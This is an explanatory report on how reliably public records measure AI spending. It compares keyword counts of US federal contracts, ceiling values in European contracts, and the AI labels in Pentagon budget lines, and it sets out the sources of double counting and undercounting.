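# How Reliably Public Data Measure Government and Private AI Spending

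## What counts as AI spending and which public records show it

AI spending is the money that governments, companies and other organisations pay to develop, buy and run artificial intelligence. Few organisations record it under that name, so researchers, officials and forecasters estimate it from records kept for other purposes: contract notices, budget documents, research grants, patents, company accounts and purchases of the specialised chips that run AI. Governments use the estimates to compare themselves with rivals, and forecasters use them to judge how quickly an AI ability will spread from the firm that first develops it to other firms, states and users.

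Published totals of AI spending differ widely, and much of the difference comes from counting different things. The OECD's *Measuring AI investment* notes that the figures mix actual expenditures, soft commitments, budget allocations and multi-year political plans. Some totals cover only research, while others include military use. An estimator therefore has to decide what to measure before choosing any data, mainly which activities count as AI and at what point between the legislature and the supplier to count the money.

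### Which activities count

Spending on AI research funds new methods and models and the people who develop them. Spending on AI tools buys ready-to-use products, such as the facial-matching licence that the US Department of Homeland Security bought to help check travellers' identities at airports. Spending on general computing covers chips, cloud services and data centres, which can train a language model one month and run a weather simulation the next. Spending on ordinary products that include some AI is the hardest to count.

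*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, describes a federal agency that bought software to track the maintenance of buildings and equipment. The vendor included a customer-service chatbot that the agency had never asked for. If the licence cost $5 million (an invented price), an analyst could count all of it as AI spending, none of it, or whatever share they attribute to the chatbot.

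*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, a memorandum to federal agencies from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), covers AI integrated into another system but does not apply to ordinary commercial products that happen to include some AI, for example word processors. OMB wrote the rule to determine which purchases must follow its AI buying procedures, so estimators don't have to use it to measure spending. The maintenance software could plausibly fall on either side of the rule, but an estimator who uses it can at least tell readers what the estimate counts as AI.

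The definition of AI spending greatly affects the totals. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compilation of AI statistics from Stanford University, puts US federal spending on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024 at about $20.4 billion. Grants make up $15.9 billion of that, and by 2024 roughly 40% of the grant money came from the Department of Health and Human Services, which funds medical research. A grant to find tumours with machine learning counts as AI research under a broad definition but as cancer research under a narrow one. The total alone does not show how much of the spending would count under a narrow definition.

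Most of the contracts that GAO examined were for services, often subscriptions. A product bought outright appears in the records once, while a subscription appears every year, so a shift from products to subscriptions also changes yearly totals, even if agencies use the same amount of AI.

### One contract, five numbers

Suppose a benefits agency wants software that reads claim letters. In February the government submits a budget request, asking the legislature for $40 million for the project. The legislature may cut or refuse the request, and in this case it grants $30 million. This appropriation gives the agency authority to commit money for a stated purpose. In the United States, as OMB explains, Congress votes on this authority, not directly on how much agencies pay out in a year.

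In May the agency signs an umbrella contract, a multiyear agreement that sets the terms for later orders. Its ceiling, or potential value, is $120 million over five years, the most the agency could pay if it took up every option and placed every order. The supplier will probably lead its press release with this figure. The agency then places a first order for $12 million, which creates an obligation, a legal commitment to pay. By the end of the financial year the supplier has delivered some of the work and the agency has paid $7 million, which is the outlay. CBO, the budget office of Congress, describes the middle of this sequence as funds "provided, committed, and used".

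A journalist could accurately report $7 million, $12 million, $30 million, $40 million or $120 million for this one project, and the largest figure is about 17 times the smallest.

If the agency pays its own engineers $5 million to fit the software to its systems, a search of contracts misses that money, because data on contracts and grants leave out government salaries (USAspending.gov, *Federal Spending Guide*, 2023). Obligations can also shrink. If the first order costs $1 million less than expected, the agency reduces its obligation, and a search by contract then gives $11 million instead of $12 million. A search by year gives $12 million in the first year and minus $1 million in the second, when the reduction is recorded.

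Figures for real awards can differ by more than those in the invented example. In June 2025 the Pentagon announced an agreement worth up to $200 million with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, for prototype AI systems. The Pentagon obligated just under $2 million at the time of award, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025). Nine months later HigherGov, a commercial service that republishes federal award records, still listed $2.0 million in obligations and gave the potential value as $1,999,999. The ceiling in the announcement is therefore a hundred times the one a researcher would find in the database. GAO reports that the Pentagon awarded agreements with $200 million ceilings to four leading AI companies, so adding up the announced ceilings would give $800 million.

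The gap between obligations and potential value remains when many contracts are added together. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) collects federal contracts whose descriptions mention AI. These contracts total $7.2 billion in obligations and $91.8 billion in potential value. The article calls these sums a "budget", though they are neither budget requests nor appropriations.

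Outlays are closest to what most people mean by spending, and they are the right measure of the resources a government has already used. For US contracts and grants, however, agencies have had to report outlays for every award only since fiscal 2022, so older figures are incomplete. Obligations go back further, and most careful US estimates use them. European records often include neither outlays nor obligations. Stanford HAI notes that long-term purchasing agreements in Europe and the UK typically report maximum ceilings, and it presents US and European figures separately for that reason. The totals for 2013 to 2024 are similar, at about $3.7 billion in European AI contracts and $3.9 billion in American ones, but the European figure includes ceilings that governments may never reach, so it probably overstates what they paid.

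### Spending and investment

AI statistics use "investment" to mean both buying a stake in a company and buying long-lived assets such as chips. Suppose an investor pays $1 billion for new shares in an AI developer. That year the developer spends $400 million of the money on cloud computing, and the cloud company spends $250 million of that on chips. Adding the three transactions gives $1.65 billion, although the developer has spent only $400 million on AI so far. If the investor had instead bought existing shares from an early employee, the developer would have received nothing.

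National accounts, the statistics governments use to calculate GDP, define investment as acquiring lasting assets such as equipment, software and the results of research. The OECD notes that statisticians do not yet have a standard definition of AI investment as a separate asset. A broader framework it developed with the European Commission also includes skills and organisational capital.

Stanford HAI's report describes American public investment in AI as modest beside "private-sector spending", comparing $20.4 billion in contracts and grants over twelve years with $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 alone. On a fairer one-year basis, federal agencies obligated about $5.9 billion in 2024, so the private figure is nearly fifty times as large. No change of definition is likely to close a gap that size, so it is safe to conclude that private money far exceeds public money. The ratio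 itself means little, because the public figure counts commitments to suppliers and universities, while the private figure counts money that companies raised and may take years to spend.

### Where the records come from

People create each kind of record for a particular purpose, which determines what it includes and when outsiders can see it. U.S. federal contracts and grants are among the best documented. A 2006 law requires the government to publish them on one searchable site, USAspending.gov. According to the site's notes, *About the Data* (2025), contracting officers have three business days to file a report, and the contract usually appears on the site within five days of the award.

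Defense Department contracts appear in public records after a 90-day delay. The department accounted for about 74% of the AI contract money that Stanford HAI found for 2024 (including more flexible agreements like OpenAI's), so a search of the latest quarter will miss most AI contract spending.

| Record | Who creates it, and why | How late it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Government purchasing officials, because disclosure law requires it | About five days in the US; 90 days for Defense |
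| Budgets | Agencies and finance ministries, to ask the legislature for money | Requests appear months before the financial year; actual figures follow after it ends |
| Grants | Funding agencies, under disclosure law | About two weeks in the US |
| Patents | Inventors and firms, to win exclusive rights | Usually 18 months after filing |
| Company accounts | Listed companies, because securities law requires it | Weeks after the quarter or year ends |
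| Surveys | Statistical offices and research firms, to learn what organisations spend | Often one to two years |
| Chip and data centre purchases | Chip makers reporting sales, and builders seeking permits; researchers piece the evidence together | Weeks to many months; many purchases never appear |

Even the American contract data omit some spending. Agencies generally need not report purchases below about $10,000. The Postal Service, the Federal Reserve, Congress and the Intelligence Community Management Account do not report to the site. GAO had to consult a classified list of more than 200 AI-related Defense Department activities to choose its military cases.

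Subcontract records can overstate spending. The main contractors report them, and many have filed the same subcontract repeatedly, so subcontract totals sometimes exceed the value of the contract that paid for them. Adding even accurate subcontract figures to the value of the main contract counts the same money twice.

### Precision, recall and coverage

Most estimates involve sorting records into AI and everything else, and precision and recall measure how accurate the sorting is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 contracts are for AI. An analyst searches the descriptions for "artificial intelligence" and marks 40 contracts, then reads them and finds that 30 are for AI and 10 only mention it. Precision is the share of marked contracts that are for AI, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Recall is the share of all AI contracts that the search found, here 30 of 50, or 60%.

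The search returned 40 contracts, fairly close to the true total of 50, but this was partly luck because the 10 false finds offset half of the 20 misses. The estimate of spending could still be far too low if, for example, one of the missed contracts is a $100 million drone programme whose description never mentions AI. Analysts can correct for both kinds of error if they measure the error rates on a sample, in dollars as well as in numbers of contracts.

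For hardware, the matching idea is coverage, the share of existing AI chips or computing capacity that a dataset includes. If the world has 10 million AI chips and a dataset lists 2 million of them, its coverage is 20%, however accurate each entry is. Outsiders rarely know the total, so they usually have to estimate coverage.

### How accurate the figure has to be

An estimator may want a level (how much a government spends), a growth rate (how fast the spending is rising) or a ranking (who spends more). A level is the most demanding because every contract missed or wrongly counted as AI directly changes the total.

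A search that misses some AI spending can still measure growth correctly if it misses the same share each year. If true spending rises from $100 million to $150 million and a search with no false finds catches 60% of the money in both years, it finds $60 million and then $90 million. Both totals are too low, but the 50% growth rate is correct. If officials start writing "AI" into more contract descriptions because the term has become fashionable, and the search catches 80% in the second year, it finds $120 million and spending appears to have doubled. Such changes in wording are a serious concern for any AI series that covers the past few years.

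A ranking of countries by AI spending can be wrong when a search finds a larger share of one country's spending than of another's. If country A spends $100 million and country B spends $80 million, but the search finds 60% of A's spending and 90% of B's, B appears to spend more, at $72 million to A's $60 million. Countries' different languages, disclosure laws and purchasing systems make such errors likely, so a ranking is reliable mainly when the gap is large.

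Stanford HAI's count of state-backed AI supercomputers, which uses data from the research group Epoch AI, is 85 for China, 44 for Europe and Central Asia, and 41 for North America. According to a footnote, the data are a proxy and do not measure all of a country's computing capacity. China would probably still lead if the dataset had missed a fair number of machines, but Europe and Central Asia's lead of three over North America could disappear if it had missed a handful of American ones. The count also does not measure the size of each machine.

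## Counting government AI contracts by keyword

The simplest way to estimate what a government spends on AI contracts is a keyword count, which adds up the money on every contract record that contains a term such as "artificial intelligence". Three recent counts of US federal AI contracts come to roughly $0.6 billion, $1.9 billion and $2.9 billion a year. The counts cover somewhat different years and use different rules for what to search and how much of each contract to include.

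### Setting up the search

The analyst first picks a database. US purchasing officers file their awards in the Federal Procurement Data System (FPDS), and USAspending.gov republishes them. SAM.gov, the government's notice board for suppliers, also lists requests posted before an award. In *Examining Key Tech Areas in Government Contracts Data*, the Georgetown University research centre CSET notes that one purchase can produce several records before a contract is signed, and that some requests never lead to a contract. A search that mixes notices with awards can therefore count a purchase more than once or count one that never happened.

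The database also determines which agencies the count covers. The federal tool in Digital Government Hub's *AI Acquisition Resource Dashboard* (2024) uses more than 30 million FPDS records but shows only civilian agencies, which excludes the Defense Department, by far the largest federal buyer of AI.

The analyst must also choose which descriptions to search. A contract has an opening description, and officials often add a line for each later order or amendment. Searching only the opening description misses any AI the agency adds later. Searching every transaction catches it, but the analyst must then decide how much of the contract to count as AI.

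Keyword searches can count unrelated contracts and miss AI contracts. The letters "ai" occur in "aircraft", "training" and "maintenance", so the analyst has to match "AI" as a separate word, but that search misses "JAIC", the acronym of the Pentagon's former Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Searching for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" would also miss a contract for "a neural network to read X-rays".

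Short search terms can also match company names. Denford and colleagues' 2026 article continues a series that began with Brookings' 2022 report, *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government*. In that first report, a vendor called AI Solutions held 56 contracts with NASA, roughly 70% of NASA's contracts in the main industry group. The only other vendors with more than five contracts were AI Signal Research and AI Biosciences. All three names begin with the search term "AI", which suggests that the search was matching names as well as purchases. In the next batch of contracts, no vendor had more than four, and AI Signal Research had none. The firms may have won less work, or the search may have stopped matching names.

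Stanford HAI used a longer keyword list for its AI Index. Its analysts started with AI terms, used a word-similarity model to suggest related ones, and reviewed the suggestions by hand. Software then scored how likely each matching record was to concern AI. Staff read the records that scored below 20%, along with every high-value tender. These checks can remove wrong matches but cannot find contracts that use none of the listed terms.

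Sources assign contracts to periods differently, so it is easy to compare figures that cover different periods. Denford and colleagues use a contract's effective date, while Stanford HAI dates each transaction separately. Deltek, a company that sells market data to government contractors, uses federal fiscal years, which begin in October. Data for recent months are also incomplete. Denford and colleagues published on 18 May 2026 and cover contracts up to March, but Defense records appear 90 days late, so any from after mid-February would not yet have been public.

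Finally, the analyst chooses whether to count obligations or ceilings and how to handle missing dollar values, which in effect count as zero if left blank. Only 504 of the 663 contracts in the first Brookings report had a dollar value. In the previous edition of Stanford's index, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), 26.8% of the matching tenders lacked a dollar value.

### Three totals for one government

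| Count | Period | What the analysts added up | Total | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denford and colleagues | Sept 2023 to March 2026 | All obligations on contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description | $7.2bn | $2.9bn |
| Deltek | Oct 2021 to Sept 2024 | Obligations on main contracts, including orders under umbrella contracts | $5.6bn | $1.9bn |
| Stanford HAI | 2022 to 2024 | Obligations made after AI first appears in an award | $1.9bn | $0.6bn |

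Stanford HAI reports 3,347 government AI contracts totaling $3.9 billion from 2013 to 2024. Its cumulative chart shows $2.0 billion through 2021, leaving $1.9 billion for 2022 to 2024. That is about a third of the total in Deltek's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025).

The three-month difference between fiscal and calendar years explains little of this gap, because neither series changed much. Deltek's total grew 6% over the period, and Stanford HAI's rose from about $0.58 billion in 2022 to $0.69 billion in 2024. Stanford HAI separately lists other transaction agreements, which are flexible deals, like OpenAI's with the Pentagon, that mostly fall outside federal purchasing rules. Including them would bring its three-year total to about $2.3 billion.

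Most of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in which contracts each source counts. Deltek's article gives no search terms, but it attributes the 2023 peak to orders under two Defense programmes, Technology Synchronization of Business Operation Services and JAIC Warfighter Decision Support. Neither name would match a search for "AI" as a separate word. An analyst who knows that a programme buys AI can count all of its orders, including any for ordinary software and support. Deltek's total may therefore include AI that Stanford HAI missed, as well as general IT work that Stanford HAI was right to leave out.

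Denford and colleagues' total is harder to reconcile with the others. Their series implies obligations of about $250 million a year from January 2022 to September 2023, less than half of Stanford HAI's figure, and $2.9 billion a year after that, about four times what Stanford HAI found for 2024.

Stanford HAI's data end in December 2024, so a surge in 2025 could explain the reversal, but obligations would have had to rise to about seven times their 2024 rate. Stanford HAI's figures imply about $0.9 billion of obligations between September 2023 and the end of 2024. To reach $7.2 billion, agencies would have had to obligate another $6.3 billion in the next 15 months, or about $5 billion a year.

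Some of that increase may well be real. GAO reports that Congress recently appropriated about $1.7 billion for AI across the government, and agencies can also buy AI from their general budgets. But Denford and colleagues' rule counts every dollar on a contract whose description mentions AI. If officials started adding the term to descriptions of large technical-services contracts, the total would have risen sharply without a matching rise in AI purchases. Someone would have to read the largest contracts to tell how much each explanation contributes.

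### Counting money only after AI appears

Suppose an agency signs an IT support contract in 2016 and obligates $10 million a year under it. At the start of 2022 it adds a $2 million chatbot through an amendment that mentions AI. By the end of 2024 the agency has obligated $92 million in total.

Until its 2025 edition, the AI Index would have counted the whole $92 million. If one transaction in an award matched, its analysts included the award's full history of obligations. They did this because agencies sometimes reduce old obligations, and counting only a reduction unrelated to AI could distort the total. But as agencies added AI to more old contracts, this method raised the estimates for the years before those contracts involved AI.

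Stanford HAI now counts only the obligations that come after AI first appears in an award. It also ignores reductions reported within a year of the first AI transaction, since many of these close out earlier work. In the example, the new rule gives $32 million, which is much closer to the chatbot's $2 million but still 16 times too high, because the rule counts all later obligations on the contract, whether or not they pay for AI.

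The new rule lowered the published totals. The AI Index's 2025 edition put US contracts for 2013 to 2023 at $5.2 billion, while the 2026 edition's chart shows $3.2 billion for the same years, 38% less. The figure for 2023 alone dropped from $831 million to about $640 million. Stanford HAI says the rule cuts the early years most, which also makes spending appear to grow faster. Combining the 2025 edition's historical figures with the 2026 edition's latest year would mix two measures.

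### Checking the Brookings growth rates

Denford and colleagues report that obligations rose 966% between their 2024 and 2026 reports, from $675 million to $7.2 billion, and that ceilings rose 1,912%, from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion. The batches of contracts behind the three reports cover about 63, 20 and 30 months, so the totals need converting to yearly rates, but only after checking what each one contains.

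The 2026 article gives the Defense Department 657 contracts in the 2024 batch, but the whole batch has only 489. The 657 includes contracts from before that batch. An earlier report, *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (Larson, Denford and colleagues, 2024), shows Defense growing from 254 contracts to 657, so only 403 were new.

The dollar totals appear to be cumulative too. Larson and colleagues put obligations on new contracts in the two main industry groups at $383 million. That is nearly all of the $414 million rise in obligations but only 57% of the $675 million total. The 2026 batch, however, seems to contain only new contracts, because NASA's count fell from 115 to 71, which could not happen in a running total.

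After subtracting the older contracts, the yearly rates are:

| Contracts starting | Months | New contracts per month | Obligations per year | Ceilings per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2016 to Jan 2022 | 63 | 7 | $50m | $68m |
| Jan 2022 to Sept 2023 | 20 | 24 | $250m | $2.5bn |
| Sept 2023 to March 2026 | 30 | 58 | $2.9bn | $37bn |

On these figures, obligations grew nearly 12-fold between the last two periods, slightly more than the published figure of almost 11-fold. The published figure's cumulative base understated growth and its longer final period overstated it, so the two errors roughly cancelled out. Ceilings grew about 15-fold, compared with a published 20-fold. The number of new contracts per month grew only 2.4-fold, so most of the increase in money came from larger contracts.

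The dates are also uncertain. Larson and colleagues say their new contracts cover a single year, ending in August 2023, but in the 2026 article the same 489 contracts cover 20 months. If the single year is right, obligations grew about sevenfold and ceilings about ninefold.

The baseline has also changed. The first report counted 663 contracts and more than $1 billion in its main industry group alone. Larson and colleagues later put the same set at 472 contracts with $261 million in obligations, and neither later publication explains the change. Compared with the original $1 billion, the $675 million in the 2024 report would have been a decrease.

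The industry breakdown in the 2026 article is also out of date. It repeats the 2024 report's figures, and the obligations it gives for new contracts in the two leading industry groups come to about 5% of the $7.2 billion total. The article uses the breakdown to conclude that these groups make up 98% of federal AI spending, but its data do not support that claim for 2026. *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (Dawson, Denford and Desouza, 2026), a summary on IBM's website, repeats the claim.

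Even so, the obligations found by this search rose at least sevenfold on any reasonable reading of the dates. It is unclear how much of that increase was money for AI.

### When a few umbrella contracts make the total

Almost all of the $4.2 billion rise in ceilings in the 2024 report came from 251 new contracts under which agencies had obligated nothing. Larson and colleagues found that 226 of them had a ceiling of exactly $15 million and 25 had a ceiling of $30 million, for a total of $4.14 billion, or 98% of the rise. Larson and colleagues think officials set the ceilings at the largest amount they had authority to sign for, to leave room for later orders. If so, the ceilings reflect signing limits more than how much AI the government planned to buy.

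They nevertheless interpret the pattern as a move "from experimentation to implementation". That could be right, but 251 contracts with no funded orders are weak evidence for it.

Contracts that agencies price order by order also make up most of the $91.8 billion in the 2026 report. Defense accounts for $90.7 billion of that total. Dawson and colleagues report that Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC dominate contract value, so a few large agreements probably supply much of the ceiling. A single umbrella contract with a $10 billion ceiling would account for 11% of the total even if nobody ever ordered from it.

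Shared ceilings can inflate a sum further. In 2022 the Pentagon awarded Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon cloud computing contracts with a shared ceiling of $9 billion. If a database lists the full $9 billion beside each company, an analyst who adds the four records gets $36 billion.

Adding up obligations excludes unused contract ceilings, but a few agreements can still make up most of the total. In Deltek's count, $3.5 billion of the $5.6 billion went through Alliant 2, an umbrella contract that agencies across the government can use to buy IT services. Some of that money may not have bought AI. If half of the Alliant 2 orders by value were for general IT support, Deltek's total would fall to about $3.9 billion.

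The average contract in Stanford HAI's data is worth nearly $1.2 million, but the median is about $150,000, so a small number of large awards make up much of the total. An analyst with limited time should read the largest matching contracts first and publish the total with and without them.

### Why European totals are not comparable

Stanford HAI's $3.7 billion total for Europe includes contract ceilings, the most a government may spend, while its American total counts obligations, the money agencies have committed to spend. This is because many European governments buy through umbrella contracts called framework agreements, or through dynamic purchasing systems, which are open lists of approved suppliers who compete for orders. Public notices for these arrangements rarely show how much the government later ordered, or when.

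The Brookings batches suggest that no standard ratio can convert ceilings into spending. Ceilings were 1.4 times obligations in the first batch and about 13 times in the latest. Dividing Europe's $3.7 billion by those ratios would give anything from $0.3 billion to $2.7 billion, and even this range depends on European contracts following American patterns.

Ceiling values also obscure when spending occurs. Britain's cumulative total rose by about $0.6 billion in 2021 and by less than $0.1 billion in 2022. Recording a few large agreements at full value in the year of award would produce such a jump, whether or not the buying took place that year.

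Publication rules also differ between countries. EU law requires governments to publish tenders above certain values on Tenders Electronic Daily (TED), the EU's procurement site, and some countries also publish smaller ones. This may help explain why Denmark's median AI contract is almost $1.1 million while the British and German medians are below $500,000. Northern Ireland is missing from the British data because its procurement site doesn't offer bulk downloads of its records.

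The AI Index's comparison of the US and Britain changed sharply between editions. The 2025 edition put the US total for 2013 to 2023 at $5.2 billion, about nine times Britain's $568 million. The 2026 edition gives about $3.2 billion and $1.1 billion for the same years, a ratio of less than three. The new rule on obligations lowered the US figure, but it does not apply to the British data, which the analysts must have collected or matched differently for the 2026 edition. The 2025 edition warned against comparing countries directly, and the size of these revisions supports that warning.

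### What the descriptions leave out

Contract descriptions miss AI that agencies did not plan to buy. GAO found several cases in which vendors introduced AI to agencies that had set no requirement for it, including building-maintenance software that came with an unrequested chatbot. Officials have little reason to mention AI when they describe such purchases.

An agency can also buy one AI system through several contracts. To examine 13 AI acquisitions, GAO had to review 44 contracts and agreements. A keyword search can find the award that names the AI and miss another that pays for testing or support. GAO started from the agencies' published inventories of their AI uses and asked officials which contracts paid for them. That method can find contracts whose descriptions never mention AI, but it needs the officials' cooperation, and the Defense Department does not have to publish an inventory.

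Searches of ordinary contracts leave out other transaction agreements. Stanford HAI found 185 of these agreements for AI, worth $650 million, or about 14% of its combined total for contracts and agreements. Counting grants requires a separate method.

Cloud contracts are hard to classify because they can pay for storing payroll records or for training a model. CSET, working with the data company Govini, found 827 contracts that mention Microsoft's Azure cloud platform in the title or description. Counting them all as AI would include a lot of ordinary computing, but excluding them all would miss any AI that agencies ran on Azure. Searching for Microsoft as the supplier does not help much, since any contractor can use Azure to fulfil a contract.

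Keyword searches can also miss AI work done by subcontractors. If a defence contractor wins an award for "mission support" and pays a specialist to build its image-recognition software, the public description of the main award may never mention AI. Deltek counts only main contracts. An analyst who finds such a subcontract can avoid double counting by reclassifying that part of the main contract as AI.

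Secrecy and vague wording also hide contracts from keyword searches. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) searched SAM.gov and USAspending.gov for military systems that use language models, with terms such as "LLM", "AI agent" and "course of action generation". Many contracts omitted technical details because the work was classified or commercially sensitive, so the paper added defence news reports and company statements. It still described the result as conservative.

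Even a complete list of purchases would not show how much agencies use what they buy. As *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) points out, procurement records are better evidence of which models agencies license than of which offices use them routinely. GAO cites a federal estimate that agencies more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, while the contract obligations in Stanford HAI's data rose about 8%.

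### Expert curation and language models

CSET and Govini tried to improve on a raw search by starting from contract data that Govini had cleaned and organised. They found 806 contracts that explicitly mention AI or machine learning, worth $536 million since 2005, with more than half of the money in 2022. ECS Federal, which Stanford HAI also identifies as the top AI contractor, held four of these contracts, worth $78 million.

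Stanford HAI's chart starts eight years later than CSET's count but reaches about $2.6 billion by the end of 2022, nearly five times CSET's total. CSET expected its figure to be too low because it excludes services in which AI is one component and contracts whose text doesn't mention AI. Clean data made the records easier to analyse, but the count still depended on officials using the right words.

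CSET then searched for a supplier, which requires knowing the market. It found 54 federal contracts with DataRobot, which sells software for building and managing AI models. All were from the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security. Defense had twice as many contracts, but Homeland Security's disclosed spending was seven times as high. Defense contracts were more likely to have no dollar amount, so the ranking by spending may reflect what was disclosed more than what was bought. A list of AI suppliers also goes out of date quickly and tends to leave out new firms.

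Language models can classify a contract by the meaning of its description. A contract for "software that predicts pump failures from sensor readings" contains no standard AI term, but a model can recognise it as likely machine learning. The World Bank's *AI Procurement Contracts* (2026) used GPT-5 to classify 6,127,564 contracts from the Bank itself, TED and the Open Contracting Partnership, which promotes open procurement data. Its dataset contains 17,865 contracts, about 0.3% of those classified, that GPT-5 classified as AI and for which a country income group was available.

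Because the share is so low, even a small error rate matters. If the model wrongly accepted one in every 1,000 contracts unrelated to AI, it would produce about 6,100 false finds across six million contracts, equal to a third of the published dataset. The catalogue entry gives no error rate, so a user should check a sample by hand before relying on the count. A later model may also classify some contracts differently from GPT-5, and an analyst who changes models partway through a series could mistake the change for growth in spending. Reclassifying every year's contracts with the same model avoids that problem, but no model can tell whether a contract involves AI from a vague description such as "technical support services".

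## Budget lines labelled as AI

A keyword count of contracts depends on how purchasing officers describe what they buy. Budget documents come before the contracts, and officials sometimes mark a line in them as AI or list it under an AI heading. These labels can cover spending whose contract descriptions never mention AI. But they depend on what officials chose to include, and the Pentagon has used a different heading for its AI total in each of its last three budget requests.

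### How officials make a label

Each line in the US defence budget has a title, a code and a written justification of what the money will buy. The office that runs a programme usually drafts the justification. The comptroller, the department's chief financial officer, compiles the lines and groups some under headings for summaries and briefings. Congress votes on accounts and lines, so nobody outside the executive branch has to approve a heading such as "AI and autonomy".

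Officials who label spending as AI must decide how much of a programme the label covers. They can label the whole programme, label only an estimated AI share, or leave out any programme that is not mainly AI. They seldom state which rule they followed when they publish totals.

Outsiders often cannot check the total a department reports under a label such as AI. The Pentagon reported requesting $13.5 billion for hypersonic defence in fiscal 2027, but the Congressional Research Service could not fully identify the budget lines behind that figure and left it out of its tables. An AI total can be just as hard to check if the department doesn't list the budget lines it includes.

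### Three years of Pentagon totals

The official AI figure for fiscal 2025 was $1.8 billion, while Deltek counted $20.9 billion that year in programmes that use AI in part or in total. The two figures would agree if AI made up about 9% of the spending in Deltek's programmes. That share is plausible for aircraft or command systems with some AI software, but it cannot be confirmed from the totals alone. The official figure may also leave out AI inside larger weapons programmes, so actual AI spending probably lies between the two.

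For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for "AI and autonomy", including $9.4 billion for aerial drones. Remote pilots fly many military drones, and even a drone that navigates by itself needs an airframe, an engine and sensors. Without the aerial drones, the request was $4.0 billion. Comparing the earlier $1.8 billion with $13.4 billion shows a sevenfold rise, most of it from the drones.

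The heading changed again for fiscal 2027. The *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, lists $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy".

| Item | Request | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Drones: purchases | $16.9bn | Unmanned systems for air, sea and land |
| Drones: defence against them | $14.4bn | Interceptors and protection for more than 250 sites |
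| Drones: logistics | $13.5bn | Leased sites, container platforms and transport |
| Drones: collaborative autonomy | $4.5bn | Software and interfaces that let systems work together |
| Drones: force generation | $4.3bn | Personnel, exercises and upkeep |
| Sovereign AI infrastructure | $46.0bn | Data centres, chips and computing services |
| AI-enabled deterrence | $2.4bn | Classified |
| AI "pace-setting projects" | $0.5bn | AI for cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance |

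The drone items total $53.6 billion, and the other three, which have AI in their names, total $48.9 billion. Adding the collaborative software to those three gives $53.4 billion, while excluding data centres and chips as general computing reduces the three to $2.9 billion. An estimator can defend $48.9 billion, $53.4 billion or $2.9 billion by stating the definition used, but the full $102.5 billion is harder to defend because it includes shipping containers.

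The drone money is also easy to double-count. The Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026), a briefing, lists the $53.6 billion and another $20.6 billion for "other" autonomous and remotely operated systems, which together make up the "over $74B" in its headline. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, also reports $20.6 billion, but for counter-drone systems, and includes $14.4 billion of that in the $53.6 billion. By MeriTalk's breakdown, adding $53.6 billion and $20.6 billion counts the $14.4 billion twice.

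The 2027 request also covers more than one year. The department calls its drone programme a multi-year investment, and MeriTalk describes the $46 billion the same way. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department's acting comptroller told reporters that this type of funding gave officials more flexibility over when to obligate it. The $102.5 billion total is 57 times the $1.8 billion for 2025, two years earlier, but the two totals cover different things over different lengths of time.

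### One AI programme, three totals

News reports gave the cost of the AI infrastructure programme as $46 billion, $29.5 billion and $4.2 billion. Each figure is correct for the documents it came from. The department's list of budget lines splits the programme into three parts:

| Title of the budget line | Type of money | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Major Equipment, OSD | Procurement, Office of the Secretary of Defense | $29.5bn |
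| Sovereign Artificial Intelligence (AI) Infrastructure | Procurement, Defense Information Systems Agency | $4.2bn |
| Defense Information Systems Agency | Operations, same agency | $12.3bn |

Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* used the second line of the procurement list, the only one with the programme's name. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* used the first line, which pays for what the department calls the AI Arsenal. A reader of both articles might take the figures for competing estimates of one programme or for the budgets of two separate programmes. Together they come to $33.7 billion, which is all of the procurement money but excludes the $12.3 billion for operations.

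A fourth figure, $58.5 billion, covers AI together with joint command and control, the systems that connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed services. MeriTalk reports that it includes the $46 billion and support for the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network. The remaining $12.5 billion therefore mixes AI and communications. It may overlap with the $2.9 billion for the two smaller AI items, so adding the two amounts could count some money twice.

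The biggest part of the programme has the least informative title, "Major Equipment". The Department of War's *Defense-Wide Justification Book Volume 1 of 2* (2026) shows that this line rises from $474 million in fiscal 2025 to $30.7 billion in fiscal 2027. The AI Arsenal accounts for $29.5 billion of that, and another $1 billion would start a national investment fund. The $29.5 billion appears in the summary at the front of the book. The line's detailed table covers only the regular budget, so every entry for its AI Arsenal "strategy development" item is blank or zero.

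Counting this whole line as AI would make the 2027 figure only 4% too high, but it would be badly wrong for 2026, when $1.2 billion of the line was for low-cost weapons. Analysts therefore need to recheck a line's contents each year, even when its title and code stay the same.

Defence Blog notes that the infrastructure programme had no funding in 2025 or 2026. But the justification book describes the AI Arsenal as a move away from "scattered clusters" of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, so the department was already paying for such hardware under other budget titles. A new label can make existing spending look like a new activity. The number of chips the $46 billion could buy depends partly on how much of it is spent on buildings.

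### The AI2 line

Searching the titles of budget lines without reading the justifications would find about 9% of the $48.9 billion in items with AI in their names. Only one line, worth $4.2 billion, has "artificial intelligence" in its title. The $2.4 billion for AI-enabled deterrence is in a line called "Multi-Domain Joint Operations", and the pace-setting projects are in "Alpha-1 Development Activities".

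Some searches would also pick up "Acquisition Integration and Interoperability (AI2)", a line on the same list that is not AI, with a request of $575.9 million. The "AI" in its title stands for "acquisition" and "integration", though some of the software it pays for may use AI. The department files it under acquisition modernisation, its effort to improve how it buys weapons and manages suppliers.

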